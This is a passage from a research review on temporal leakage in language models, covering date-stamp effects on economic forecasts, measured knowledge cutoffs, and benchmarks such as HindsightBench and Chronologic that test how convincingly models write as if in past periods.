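| Same-day, May 2021, interest rate | 0.25 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 0.25 / 2.5 |
| Same-day, May 2021, inflation | 3.1 / 3.2 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 3.1 |
| Same-day, May 2021, growth | 6.0 / 1.2 | 4.8 / 0.6 | 4.5 / −0.5 |

The November 2008 prompt gave an interest rate of 1.0 percent, growth of 0.8 percent and inflation of 3.7 percent. With the 2030 date, the models treated these figures as an inflation problem and forecast higher rates. With the real date, they usually treated them as the start of a recession and forecast cuts. Kimi-K2 wrote about impaired credit markets and share prices 40 percent below their 2007 peak, although its cutoff was November 2005.

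DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same forecast without mentioning any of those events. Its explanation, based on the figures in the prompt, was that weak growth was a greater danger than inflation, which is a reasonable view. With the same figures and a 2030 date, its explanation was that inflation was the greater danger. Comparing the two explanations reveals silent leakage that neither shows alone.

### Knowledge of the period or of the outcome

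A model can fail the three-year test without knowing how its forecast would turn out. For a forecast dated November 2008, the cutoff is three years earlier, so the test counts the bank failures as forbidden knowledge even though people already knew about them. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of 20 answers for each combination of model, variable and date (November 2008 and May 2021) and found only a few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

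The examples from May 2021 also look more like what people expected at the time than what happened. Under the real date, the models wrote about vaccines, stimulus payments and the recovery from the pandemic. They forecast inflation of 2.5 to 3.8 percent for April 2022, but US inflation that month was 8.3 percent. They forecast a Fed rate of 0 to 0.25 percent, but it had reached 0.75 percent by mid-May 2022. If the models had drawn on what happened, their forecasts should have been closer.

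But some answers did use later events. In the same-day test, Qwen3 had to forecast inflation as of August 15, 2008, when oil prices had only just begun to fall. It justified its forecast with "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009". Even with this later knowledge, it forecast inflation of 2.1 percent for July 2009, when prices were 2.1 percent lower than a year earlier.

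### Other reasons for an answer to move

A model might fail the three-year test because it misread the prompt, for instance by mistaking the current date for the cutoff, or because it responded to features of the date that have nothing to do with history. A model with leakage could still pass if it used the same forbidden knowledge under both dates and gave matching forecasts.

Dates can change a model's answers even when the task has nothing to do with any period. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) varied the current date that developers insert into system prompts. Across nine recent models, this alone changed scores by up to 14 percent on mathematical reasoning, 7 percent on writing code and 6 percent on multiple-choice questions. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more sensitive to the date. Tests that swap dates therefore need a control that measures how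 much answers vary between dates that should be equivalent.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested whether changing only the date in the prompt changes a model's forecasts. They set the cutoff at August 2025, which should exclude little or nothing that the models knew, and compared forecasts for dates from then until late 2035. They used figures for three variables from five real dates, which gave 15 combinations for each model. Kimi-K2's forecasts were stable in all 15, while DeepSeek-V3.1's changed noticeably in three and Qwen3's in seven.

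Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt, so part of their variation was seasonal. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the growth comparison using the matching month of 2030 each time, and a large difference between real and fake dates remained. In most of the other unstable cases, the variation among future dates was much smaller than the difference between the real and the fake date. For figures from February 2025, the variation and the difference were about equal, so part of Qwen3's result is doubtful.

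### Removing the date, or giving a false one

*Fake Date Tests* compares the real date only with a future date. *HindsightBench*, Jia's July 2026 preprint, adds prompts without a date and prompts with a false past date. It uses 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from January 2005 to June 2026. Each contains only figures that agencies had published by that month, without later revisions. The model reads a snapshot and writes eight trading ideas, each with a predicted direction (bearish if the prediction is a fall).

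Jia tested 15 models with four versions of each snapshot:

- the date together with other information that identifies the period
- the date alone
- no date and no identifying information
- a false date 66 months away from the true one.

The measure is the crisis-calm gap, which is the percentage of a model's ideas that are bearish in crisis months minus the percentage in calm months. The crisis months are September 2008 to February 2009, March and April 2020, and June, September and October 2022. The calm months are every month of 2013, 2014 and 2017.

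Some gap is reasonable, because the figures themselves may look worse in a crisis. The effect of the date is therefore the gap with the date minus the gap without it. For Qwen3.6-27B, an Alibaba model from 2026, the gap without a date was −3.5 points, so the model was slightly less pessimistic in crisis months than in calm ones. With the date alone added, the gap was 15.8 points. The effect of the date is

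15.8 − (−3.5) = 19.3 points,

with a 95 percent interval from 10.8 to 28.5. The figures by themselves did not make this model gloomy about the crisis months, but the date did.

Putting false dates on the figures tests whether the pessimism follows the date or the figures. September 2008 and March 2014 are 66 months apart, for example, so figures from a calm month could be labeled with a crisis date. Jia sorted the same answers into crisis and calm months twice, first by the date in the prompt and then by the true date of the figures. The effect of the false date is the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months when sorted by prompt date, minus the same gap when sorted by true date.

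| Model | Generation | Effect of the date | Effect of a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | +21.5 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | +32.6 | +45.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | +33.2 | +38.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | +23.7 | +34.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | +19.3 | +18.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | +14.4 | +18.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | +38.3 | +49.5 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | +41.6 | +30.9 |
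| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | +25.6 | +31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | +16.7 | +24.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | +6.3 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | +5.6 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | −9.6 | not measurable |

The first ten models in the table have effects clearly above zero in both columns, and the last four do not. The date alone therefore produced crisis-style pessimism in all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three measurable models from 2024.

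When given a false date, the models described the wrong period. Among the most affected models, 86 to 100 percent of answers mentioned the false year, and up to 77 percent referred to recognizable events from it. A shift of 66 months also moves the figures to a different season, so Jia repeated the test with a shift of exactly six years. The gap between false crisis dates and false calm dates then fell from 25.3 to 18.4 points.

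Adding the date had little effect when the month fell after a model's knowledge cutoff. It changed the share of bearish ideas by at most 7.3 points in the 13 models with results. Jia also tried the method on the direction of US government bond yields, with three models and 65 dates. Adding the date had a clear effect in all three, at 63.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 42.3 for DeepSeek v4-flash and 20.6 for GPT-5.4-mini. The false date had a clear effect only in Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek v4-flash.

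### What a date brings back

These results partly support using date stamps. A single line with a date makes most recent models write in the mood of that period, even when the rest of the prompt suggests a different one. This was uncertain beforehand, because van Adrichem and colleagues had found that models can repeat a stated year without treating it as the present.

However, a model's idea of the period comes partly from people who wrote about it later. They describe September 2008 as the month the financial crisis broke out, but for an investor on September 1, two weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed, it was the start of another uneasy month in the markets. For the same reason, a model given the date June 1, 1914 might write a letter that expresses worry about war, although nobody has run this test on such dates.

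Jia's results do not show how much of the pessimism depends on later knowledge, because a well-informed investor in October 2008 was pessimistic too. The pessimism also need not come from remembered prices. American share prices reached their pandemic low in March 2020 and rose for the rest of the year, so a model that recalled the outcome should have been optimistic in April. The test counts that April as a crisis month, but it pools the results for all crisis months. In the four models that Jia examined more closely, the date had no greater effect in months whose outcomes the model recalled well, unless they were also crisis months. The date therefore seems to affect the models' answers more through a period's reputation than through remembered prices.

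Silent leakage of this kind can make an answer worse, which a test of accuracy might miss or mistake for real ignorance.

Jia observes that models follow a stated date "almost without question". A person given figures from a calm month labelled October 2008 would presumably notice the mismatch. The false-date results fit Hubinger and colleagues' worry that training biases models towards events that really happened. If a prompt describes a 2008 in which the banks stayed sound, the date may still push the model's answer towards the crash, though nobody has tested this directly.

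Qian and colleagues found that a date stamp changed what models claimed to know but hardly changed their accuracy. This seems to conflict with Jia's result, but Qian's questions already named the month or quarter they asked about, so the date stamp gave the model no new clue to the period. In Jia's date-only prompts, the date stamp was the only explicit clue.

When Jia showed the models undated snapshots from up to 2024 and asked for the date, GPT-5.5 named the right year every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 96 percent of the time. Yet both were much less pessimistic about the crisis months when the prompt omitted the date. Qwen3.6-27B named the right year only 9 percent of the time but responded to a stated date about as strongly as GPT-5.5 did. A model can therefore infer a date without using it in its forecasts, and can respond strongly to a stated date that it could not have inferred.

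Other clues can matter more than the date. In GPT-5.4-mini, the date accounted for 14.4 points of the gap, and the additional identifying information added another 19.4. Comparing only the full prompt with the undated one would have made all 33.8 points look like an effect of the date. For 13 of the 15 models, though, the additional information had no detectable effect once the date was included.

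### What models guess from a date alone

A date can also change the answer of a model that knows nothing about the outcome. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (*Reading or Remembering?*, 2026) gave models only a calendar quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the US economy grew at an annual rate above or below 2 percent in that quarter. They scored the answers with AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter higher than a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

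For comparison, Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT, a family of small models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. The version with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which its training data did not cover. On a similar question, whether the Fed had raised or cut its rate on a given date, models that could not have learned the answer in training scored as high as 0.79. The researchers could not explain that score. A model's predictions for particular years or seasons may happen to match what occurred.

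So 0.5 is the wrong baseline, and a model's answer can depend on the date without any hindsight. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven modern models with versions of ChronoGPT whose training had stopped before each quarter. The ChronoGPT versions scored 0.48 on the same questions. Six of the seven modern models scored clearly higher, so their answers did reflect some hindsight.

The modern models' memory was fairly coarse. They scored 0.70 to 0.82 when the researchers compared the same quarter across different years, but 0.53 to 0.62 for quarters within the same year. Too few years contained both strong and weak quarters to show whether the within-year scores were better than chance. These results fit Jia's view that a date brings back the general character of a period.

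The models' memory of which years were good did not measurably improve forecasts made from documents. Arunkumar and colleagues had the models read the Fed's statements and minutes, then added their readings to a statistical forecast of growth. The models with later knowledge reduced the forecast error by a few percent at most compared with ChronoGPT. With 50 quarters of data, the researchers could detect only improvements of 8.8 percent or more, so a small advantage may exist. The measured advantage also depended on which pandemic year they left out.

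### Why newer models respond more strongly

Jia's data do not show why the date affects newer models and not older ones. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each use about 3 billion parameters at a time, and only the newer one responded to the date. Remembering outcomes is not enough either, since Llama 3.1 70B could recall them up to its stated cutoff and the date still did not change its outlook.

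Alibaba might have changed its training method between the two Qwen versions, or the newer model might have been trained on more recent text. Among the 12 models that could recall outcomes better than chance, all those with knowledge cutoffs of April 2024 or earlier ignored the date, and all those with later cutoffs responded to it. Sorting the models by generation instead of cutoff gets one wrong. As Jia points out, it would be strange for one more month of text to make all the difference, but the data don't rule out some effect of more recent text.

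The 2024 result is also weaker than "none of three" suggests. The two smaller Llama models in the table recalled outcomes no better than chance, so they had little memory that a date could bring back. Only Llama 3.1 70B provides real evidence. Jia excluded a fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, because only 52 percent of its answers followed the required format and its dated and undated answers covered different months. In the months covered by both, which included only 3 of the 11 crisis months, the effect would have been 48.6 points, the largest of any model. Jia printed this figure and explained why it is unreliable.

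For every model, the contrast rests on 11 crisis months from three episodes. Jia repeated the analysis leaving out one episode at a time, and 57 of 60 clear results stayed clear. So no single crisis produces the whole pattern, but three episodes in one country are a narrow basis for conclusions about how models treat dates in general. Jia used English prompts and recorded only the direction of each forecast, so a model that predicted more severe falls, but not more frequent ones, would show no effect.

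### Where recall ends

Jia also needed to find where each model's knowledge ended. Developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable for this, so Jia gave each model only a month and asked 20 times which way the market had moved. Jia set the cutoff at the last month for which a model gave a direction in more than a tenth of its answers. Three small models gave only guesses, so Jia assigned them no cutoff.

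Among the other 12 models, the measured dates ran from December 2023 to October 2025, a spread of 22 months. Seven had an official cutoff for comparison:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Last month of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 |
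| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 |

Recall ended early in five models, by up to eight months. Their training data may still have included news from those months, without the models learning enough to recall which way the market went. *FinCutBench* tested other facts and found a cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5 that matched Anthropic's date, so a cutoff measured on one task may not hold for another.

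The measured dates also depend on Jia's settings. For nine of the 12 models, the date was nearly the same at any threshold between 5 and 20 percent, but Kimi-K2.6's date moved by up to nine months across that range. Making the sampling less random moved one model's date by four months.

Errors of this size can change a conclusion. One model named the right year for 11 of 16 undated snapshots from 2025 and 2026, but its recall extended into nine of the 17 months in that period. For the months it could not remember, it was right only three times out of eight, so the overall score overstates how well it could infer the year for a time it had never read about.

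### Results that depend on how the model runs

The same model can give different results depending on how a company runs it. Providers often store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization, to save memory and computing time. Jia ran Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of precision:

| Precision | Effect of the date | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | +17.2 | 6.6 to 28.0 |
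| 8-bit (used in the main results) | +19.3 | 10.8 to 28.5 |
| 16-bit | +5.6 | −2.3 to 13.4 |

At the highest precision, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The dated prompts gave about the same crisis-calm gap at every level, so the difference came from the undated ones. Without a date, the model was 6.6 points more bearish in crisis months than in calm ones at 16 bits, but 3.5 points less bearish at 8 bits. The 16-bit model may have recognized the crises from the figures alone, but its result varied considerably between two runs, and Jia does not claim to know the cause. The effect of the false date stayed clear at all three levels.

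Reasoning settings also matter. Kimi-K2.6's provider does not let users turn off its reasoning. When Jia asked the model to date undated snapshots, it reached its 16,384-token limit without answering for 256 of the 258 months, so the test could not measure that ability. How a program reads the answers can also change the result. Accepting answers with a misplaced comma recovered 100 answers from one model and raised its date effect by 5.8 points.

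Eliseev and Seleznev sent all their prompts through BotHub, an intermediary that gives access to many companies' models, so their results may also depend on settings they did not choose. Jia recommends recording the precision, reasoning settings and answer-reading program for every result. Jia also recommends turning off web search, since a model that can look up the period does not need to remember it. In *HindsightBench*, the same model under new settings counts as a new entry.

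## Writing like the period: style, outlook and historical formats

A date in a prompt can make a model's forecast gloomier while its prose still reads as if it were written this decade. Historians need the prose to fit the period as well. In 2025, Underwood and colleagues tried the simplest approach, giving GPT-4o the year and some authentic period writing and asking for more in the same style.

### Continuing a page from 1913

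The test passages came from books first published between 1905 and 1914, and each prompt included either one period passage or twenty.

People are poor at dating short passages, so the researchers trained a small model on American English from 1810 to 2009 to estimate publication dates. Its estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for genuine text and in the twenty-first century for GPT-4o's continuations.

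The researchers measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 (or 0.69, with natural logarithms) for distributions that do not overlap at all.

| Writer of the continuation | Divergence from genuine text |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one period passage | 0.310 |
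| GPT-4o, twenty period passages | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period passages | 0.002 |

GPT-4o did not write any more like the period with nineteen more examples. Asked to continue a passage about cold light in photography, it wrote about wildlife photographers and the "ambiance of a scene". GPT-1914, a small model the researchers trained themselves, wrote about collodion and gelatine plates and sounded right for the period. But it also gave the rule that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least", which makes no sense.

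Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting on this measure. After fine-tuning on about two thousand passages paired with their real continuations, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote prose that matched the period's dates slightly better than GPT-1914's did. But the date-guessing model had only learned to predict a year, probably from coarse features of style, so it could easily miss a modern idea in old-fashioned wording.

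### How readers judged the prose

Underwood and colleagues therefore chose 250 period passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany. Another explained beriberi, a vitamin deficiency, as a fungal disease. A third, from 1913, described a richly colored sunrise on the moon, before anyone had seen a photograph of one. They wrote a question for each passage and had models answer it.

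Expert readers first judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64 percent of GPT-4o's and 80 percent of a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's. They found the task hard, often had to look things up, and had to decide such things as how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound. They agreed with each other 79 percent of the time, but "plausible" was twice as common as "not plausible", so chance alone would have produced much of that agreement. Nobody had measured how often they would accept a genuine passage, so it is unclear how good 80 percent is.

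A second test fixed this. Readers saw four unlabeled answers to the same question, three from models and one from the period, and picked the one they thought was authentic:

| Source | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| Genuine text, 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |

Readers preferred the genuine passage to the fine-tuned model's answer by 83 to 45, although the date-guessing model could hardly distinguish the two kinds of prose. The fine-tuning for this test used about 200 passages and cost $29.50, so it is a cheap but incomplete improvement.

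The plausibility figures may overstate how well the untuned models did, because they do not penalize disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914". Depending on the model, up to 20 percent of outputs included one.

Readers can also mistake genuine period passages for machine-written ones. In *TimeCapsule*, two scholars of English each classified ten genuine Victorian excerpts and ten written by a model trained only on text from 1800 to 1875. They judged the genuine excerpts to be machine-written in 9 of 20 verdicts. One of them rejected a passage by Dickens because of "brick-and-mortar", which he thought dated from the 1990s, and accepted a generated passage partly because it was so boring. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a test of period writing needs better evidence than expert judgment.

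### How *Chronologic* scores an answer

*Chronologic*, the September 2026 benchmark, uses comparisons instead of isolated verdicts. Its questions come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The researchers avoided famous books, which models might have memorized, and added works by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. To check for memorization, they hid 60 names in passages from some of the books and asked four models to fill them in, and none of the 240 answers was right.

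In 359 cloze questions, the model fills a gap in a period passage, anything from a missing clause to the opening sentence of a paragraph. In 273 generation questions, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The other 234 questions test knowledge and inference. One is a Scottish textbook problem from 1895 about the force needed to move part of a lathe.

An answer can fail on style even if it contains no facts from after the period. An 1888 medical textbook explains blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." Asked what causes blood to flow, a modern model answered that the "primary driver" is the heart's contraction and relaxation. Every word in the model's answer existed in 1888, but writers rarely used the phrase "primary driver" before 1960. The phrase also implies that there are other drivers, while "real cause"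 implies only one cause.

To score style, the researchers trained a model to date passages and compared its errors on a candidate's answers with its errors on genuine ones. Each answer gets a percentile among genuine passages of similar length, published within ten years of the target date. If the answers were indistinguishable from the real thing, their percentiles would be evenly spread from 0 to 100. Let *W* be the distance between the actual spread and an even one (0.5 at worst), and *W₀* the distance that genuine passages show by chance. The date fidelity score is

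100 × (1 − (*W* − *W₀*) / (0.5 − *W₀*)),

with a maximum of 100. If *W* were 0.20 and *W₀* were 0.02, for instance, the score would be 62.5. Comparing errors matters because even genuine passages are hard to date, with an average error of 16.7 years for a single one. A second trained model estimates whether a human or a machine wrote the text, and the researchers turn its estimates into an authenticity score in the same way.

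Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, grades the substance of answers to 520 of the questions as pass or fail. It compares the candidate's answer with the genuine one without being told which is which, and the candidate's answer passes if the judge prefers it or declares a tie. On answers of known quality, the judge passed 2.7 percent of the wrong ones and failed 4.2 percent of the good ones.

The other 346 questions, including all the generation questions, get partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 compares each candidate with several reference answers, some genuine and some flawed, and says each time which fits the context better. From the wins and losses, a Bradley-Terry model (the same idea as a chess rating) gives every answer a strength θ, such that answer *a* beats answer *b* with probability

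1 / (1 + exp(θ_b − θ_a)).

One question asks whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones, and the frame names a US Army engineer writing about coastal forts in 1861. The two genuine answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. GPT-4o, which recommended using both kinds "until rifled technology matures further", has a strength of −1.65, so by the formula it has about a 5 percent chance of beating the weaker genuine answer. The judge recorded no reasons, but the guidelines for this question include a warning against too much confidence that rifled guns will triumph, and GPT-4o's phrase implies that they eventually will. This is a small case of silent leakage in outlook. GPT-4o still beat a genuine text from 1873, whose British author named guns in the British way and knew of large rifled pieces that were unproven in 1861. The scale therefore measures how well an answer fits a particular context,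 not just whether it is old.

The last step converts strengths to scores, with the average genuine answer set at 90. To check the scale, six readers ranked 90 pairs of answers. Two readers agreed with each other on 66.7 percent of pairs and with the scoring system on 68.9 percent, so the system is about as good as one reader. Because the judges are Claude models, the benchmark has no scores for Anthropic's own models, and a preference that Claude models share could shift the other models' scores.

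### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

Under this scoring, the models released since the 2025 study do far better than GPT-4o. The error column shows how many years too late, on average, the date-guessing model dated each model's prose.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
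| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

A date-guessing model judged GPT-4o's prose to be 79 years too modern, which agrees with the 2025 finding that a prompt cannot shift a model's style to an earlier period. It judged prose from GPT-6 Astra, without fine-tuning, to be four years too modern, so that finding no longer holds for the strongest models, at least by this measure. The four years are an average in which early and late errors cancel, so the judge may misdate individual answers by more than that.

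Models are still weakest at generation. The best score is 71.7, compared with the 90 that the researchers set for genuine answers. GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6. The high cloze scores are less informative, because the judge mostly checks whether the inserted text makes logical sense, and the surrounding passage already conveys much of the period.

Authenticity hardly improved after GPT-5.4, which scored 28.1. If a model's answers mostly fall short in the same direction, a score of 23.7 puts them on average at about the twelfth percentile of genuine passages. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving this measure much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily. Training GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from 160 period books raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4 but lowered its cloze score from 65.6 to 38.9. A historian who relied on authenticity alone would pick the fine-tuned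 model, which sounds right but gets more answers wrong.

### Questions that nobody could have answered yet

One of the 62 questions about knowledge not yet available has a frame describing a radio hobbyist's handbook of 1924 and is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. Engineers developed that antenna in the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information".

The 62 questions have no published score of their own, but a minimum can be calculated from the knowledge score, which covers them and 172 others. GPT-6 Astra lost 3.9 percent of the marks on all 234 questions, or about nine questions' worth. Even if it lost all of those marks on the 62, it would have got at least 85 percent of those questions right. The same calculation gives at least 71 percent for GPT-5.6 and no useful minimum for GPT-4o.

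This looks much better than the leakage that models show under prompted cutoffs, but the test is easier because the prompt offers "insufficient information" as a reply whenever the context could not supply an answer. The score therefore measures whether a model can date an invention, and is little evidence of how the model would write about radio in 1924 without a warning about anachronisms.

### Giving a model the wrong frame

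A good score may not depend on the frame, since the question itself often contains period wording and a strong model might answer in a general old-fashioned manner whatever the frame specifies. To test this, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the frames shuffled, so that each question came with a frame written for another. To give an invented example, the question about Macaulay and Indian education might come with a frame for an American fashion magazine.

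| Questions | Right frame | Wrong frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 68.0 | 54.3 | 13.7 |
| Knowledge and inference | 93.1 | 85.9 | 7.2 |
| Cloze | 89.9 | 83.7 | 6.2 |

All three scores fell, and generation fell most, as expected if the model uses the frame to infer who is supposed to be writing. This is the most direct evidence that a metadata frame steers a model towards a particular writer as well as a period. The drop in generation is large enough for people to notice. In the check with human readers, for each 10-point gap between two models, readers preferred the better model's answer about 5 percentage points more often than chance. By that rule, they would choose an answer written under the right frame about 57 percent of the time.

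With a wrong frame, GPT-5.4 still scored 54.3, higher than the 44.0 GPT-4.1 scored with the right one. Some of that score must come from clues in the question and some from general skill, because a frame can't help a weak writer much. Every frame in the shuffle also named a source from between 1831 and 1930, so even a wrong one placed the model in roughly the right century. The experiment therefore measures the value of the specific details, but not the value of placing the model in the past at all. A run with no frame would measure that, and would also show how much of the drop came from losing good information and how much from following bad information.

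Date fidelity fell only slightly, from 94.2 to 91.0. This is hard to interpret, since a high score would mean that the model followed the frame only if fidelity was measured against the shuffled frame's date rather than the question's own date.

A year alone seems to affect a model's writing less than a description of the writer does. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write opening chapters of literary novels. Each prompt contained a short invented biography of an author, and 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts also told the model to write as if it were a given year between 2005 and 2016 and to avoid later information. He compared the chapters using the cosine similarity of embeddings of their content, form and style.

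The stated year had no measurable effect. The average similarity was 0.580 among chapters with a year, 0.581 among chapters without one, and 0.580 between the two groups. Chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, so the description of the writer strongly affected the text.

Wilkens's result does not show that GPT-5 ignores dates. Prize-winning novels from before and after 2011 differ almost as little by the same measure, so the model had hardly any change to imitate. The chapters without a stated year were not free of period cues either, because Wilkens had GPT-5 write the biographies as if the current year were 2010. His result and the high date fidelity in *Chronologic* can both be right, because English prose style changed far more between 1831 and 1930 than between 2005 and 2016.

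### The right decade and the wrong proportions

A language model told to write something from 1884 can now produce text that comes close to that year but that people still recognize as an imitation. Underwood and colleagues attribute this to caricature, in which the models overplay whatever separates old prose from modern manners. The models' nineteenth-century novels use "thee" and "thou" in scenes where nobody would have said them, and their female characters are exaggeratedly pious. The researchers base this judgment on reading the answers and do not count how often such exaggeration occurs.

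The scores fit this explanation. A date-guessing model relies on features that were more common in some decades than others, so an imitation full of them is easy to date. A genuine page of 1884 contains a few of them, but most of its prose could come from almost any time. An exaggerated imitation can therefore be dated correctly and still fail a test that compares it with what people actually wrote. However, a model whose every answer looked like the exact middle of its period would get only about half marks for date fidelity, because genuine passages vary more than that. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3, so its prose varies in apparent date about as much as real prose does, and the exaggeration must lie in something other than the date.

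A comparison in an appendix suggests what that might be. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves, two from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s and two impostors, and asked it to identify the impostors and explain its choices. It classified all four correctly. One impostor, written by a language model, described a sleeve's shape without naming any fabric and ended by calling the effect "light and graceful". The genuine fashion copy listed a piqué dress, linen braid, nainsook and Valenciennes lace, and ended there. The magazine's writer knew that readers wanted to know what to ask for in a shop, while the imitation had the general charm that a modern reader associates with such magazines.

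A text can also describe a period's beliefs correctly but from an outsider's point of view. For the question about the soul in *The Theosophical Forum* of 1903, one of the wrong options begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and goes on to describe that doctrine accurately, as an encyclopedia would. A believer writing for other believers would have stated the doctrine without attributing it. Formats such as sermons, diaries and trade circulars carry assumptions about who is reading, and a model can copy their layout and vocabulary without those assumptions.

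Other researchers describe the same fault. The judging rubric in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives no credit for period words that merely decorate a modern answer. The historian Benjamin Breen writes in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), a post on his blog Res Obscura, that a modern chatbot playing Lincoln is still a 2026 chatbot "underneath the top hat".

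Caricature probably comes from hindsight. People of 1884 did not know which of their habits later generations would find quaint. A modern model has read a century of commentary, parody and historical fiction that dwells on those habits, which may be why it overuses them. This explanation fits with Jia's finding that a date evokes a period's reputation more than its events, but nobody has traced the piety or the "thee" and "thou" to particular training texts.

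### Models that never read anything later

Training a model only on old text should avoid the problem, since that text contains no later view of the period for the model to exaggerate. *Chronologic* includes a fair test of this because Talkie's developers built two models with the same design, one trained on English from before 1931 and the other on the modern web.

For this test the models wrote nothing. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the genuine answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones, and counted how often the genuine answer came out as the likeliest:

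| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, trained on pre-1931 text | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Talkie's twin, trained on the modern web | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

The version trained on old text did best on every test, and it answered more than twice as many cloze questions correctly as its counterpart. Modern models can do worse than random guessing on these questions because the genuine answers are long enough for style to determine which answer a model picks, and these models assign a higher probability to modern-sounding answers. Fine-tuning Qwen on period books fixed most of this problem on cloze questions but did little to improve the text it generated.

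The safety argument depends on whether a model given a period frame predicts what a writer of the period would write, and this test comes close to measuring that. An ordinary base model often fails to do so, even when the frame identifies the writer. The test covers only open models, because companies rarely let users read the necessary probabilities from their strongest models. Even Talkie picked the genuine passage on only a quarter of the generation questions.

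The order reverses when the models have to write. The version of Talkie tuned for conversation scored 32.9 on generation, better than GPT-4o's 26.0 but less than half of GPT-5.6's score. It scored 6.3 on cloze questions, apparently because it struggled to follow the instructions. Its date fidelity was 87.7, lower than GPT-5.6's, even though it was trained almost entirely on text from before 1931.

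Breen asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. One copy named Buchanan as the current president and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. Talkie's training text covers more than a century, and nothing ties the model to the last year of that text. The wording of a prompt also shifted the model within that range. A request in a modern tone produced a poem attributed to *The New York Times*, while one in an eighteenth-century tone produced older rhymes. So a model trained on old text still needs a date stamp, and has to infer what the date implies, just as a modern model does.

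A model trained on historical text may also have some later knowledge. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing talkie* that their filter missed some misdated documents and later editors' notes. Their 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They trained it to converse first on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, then by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its replies. After that stage, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

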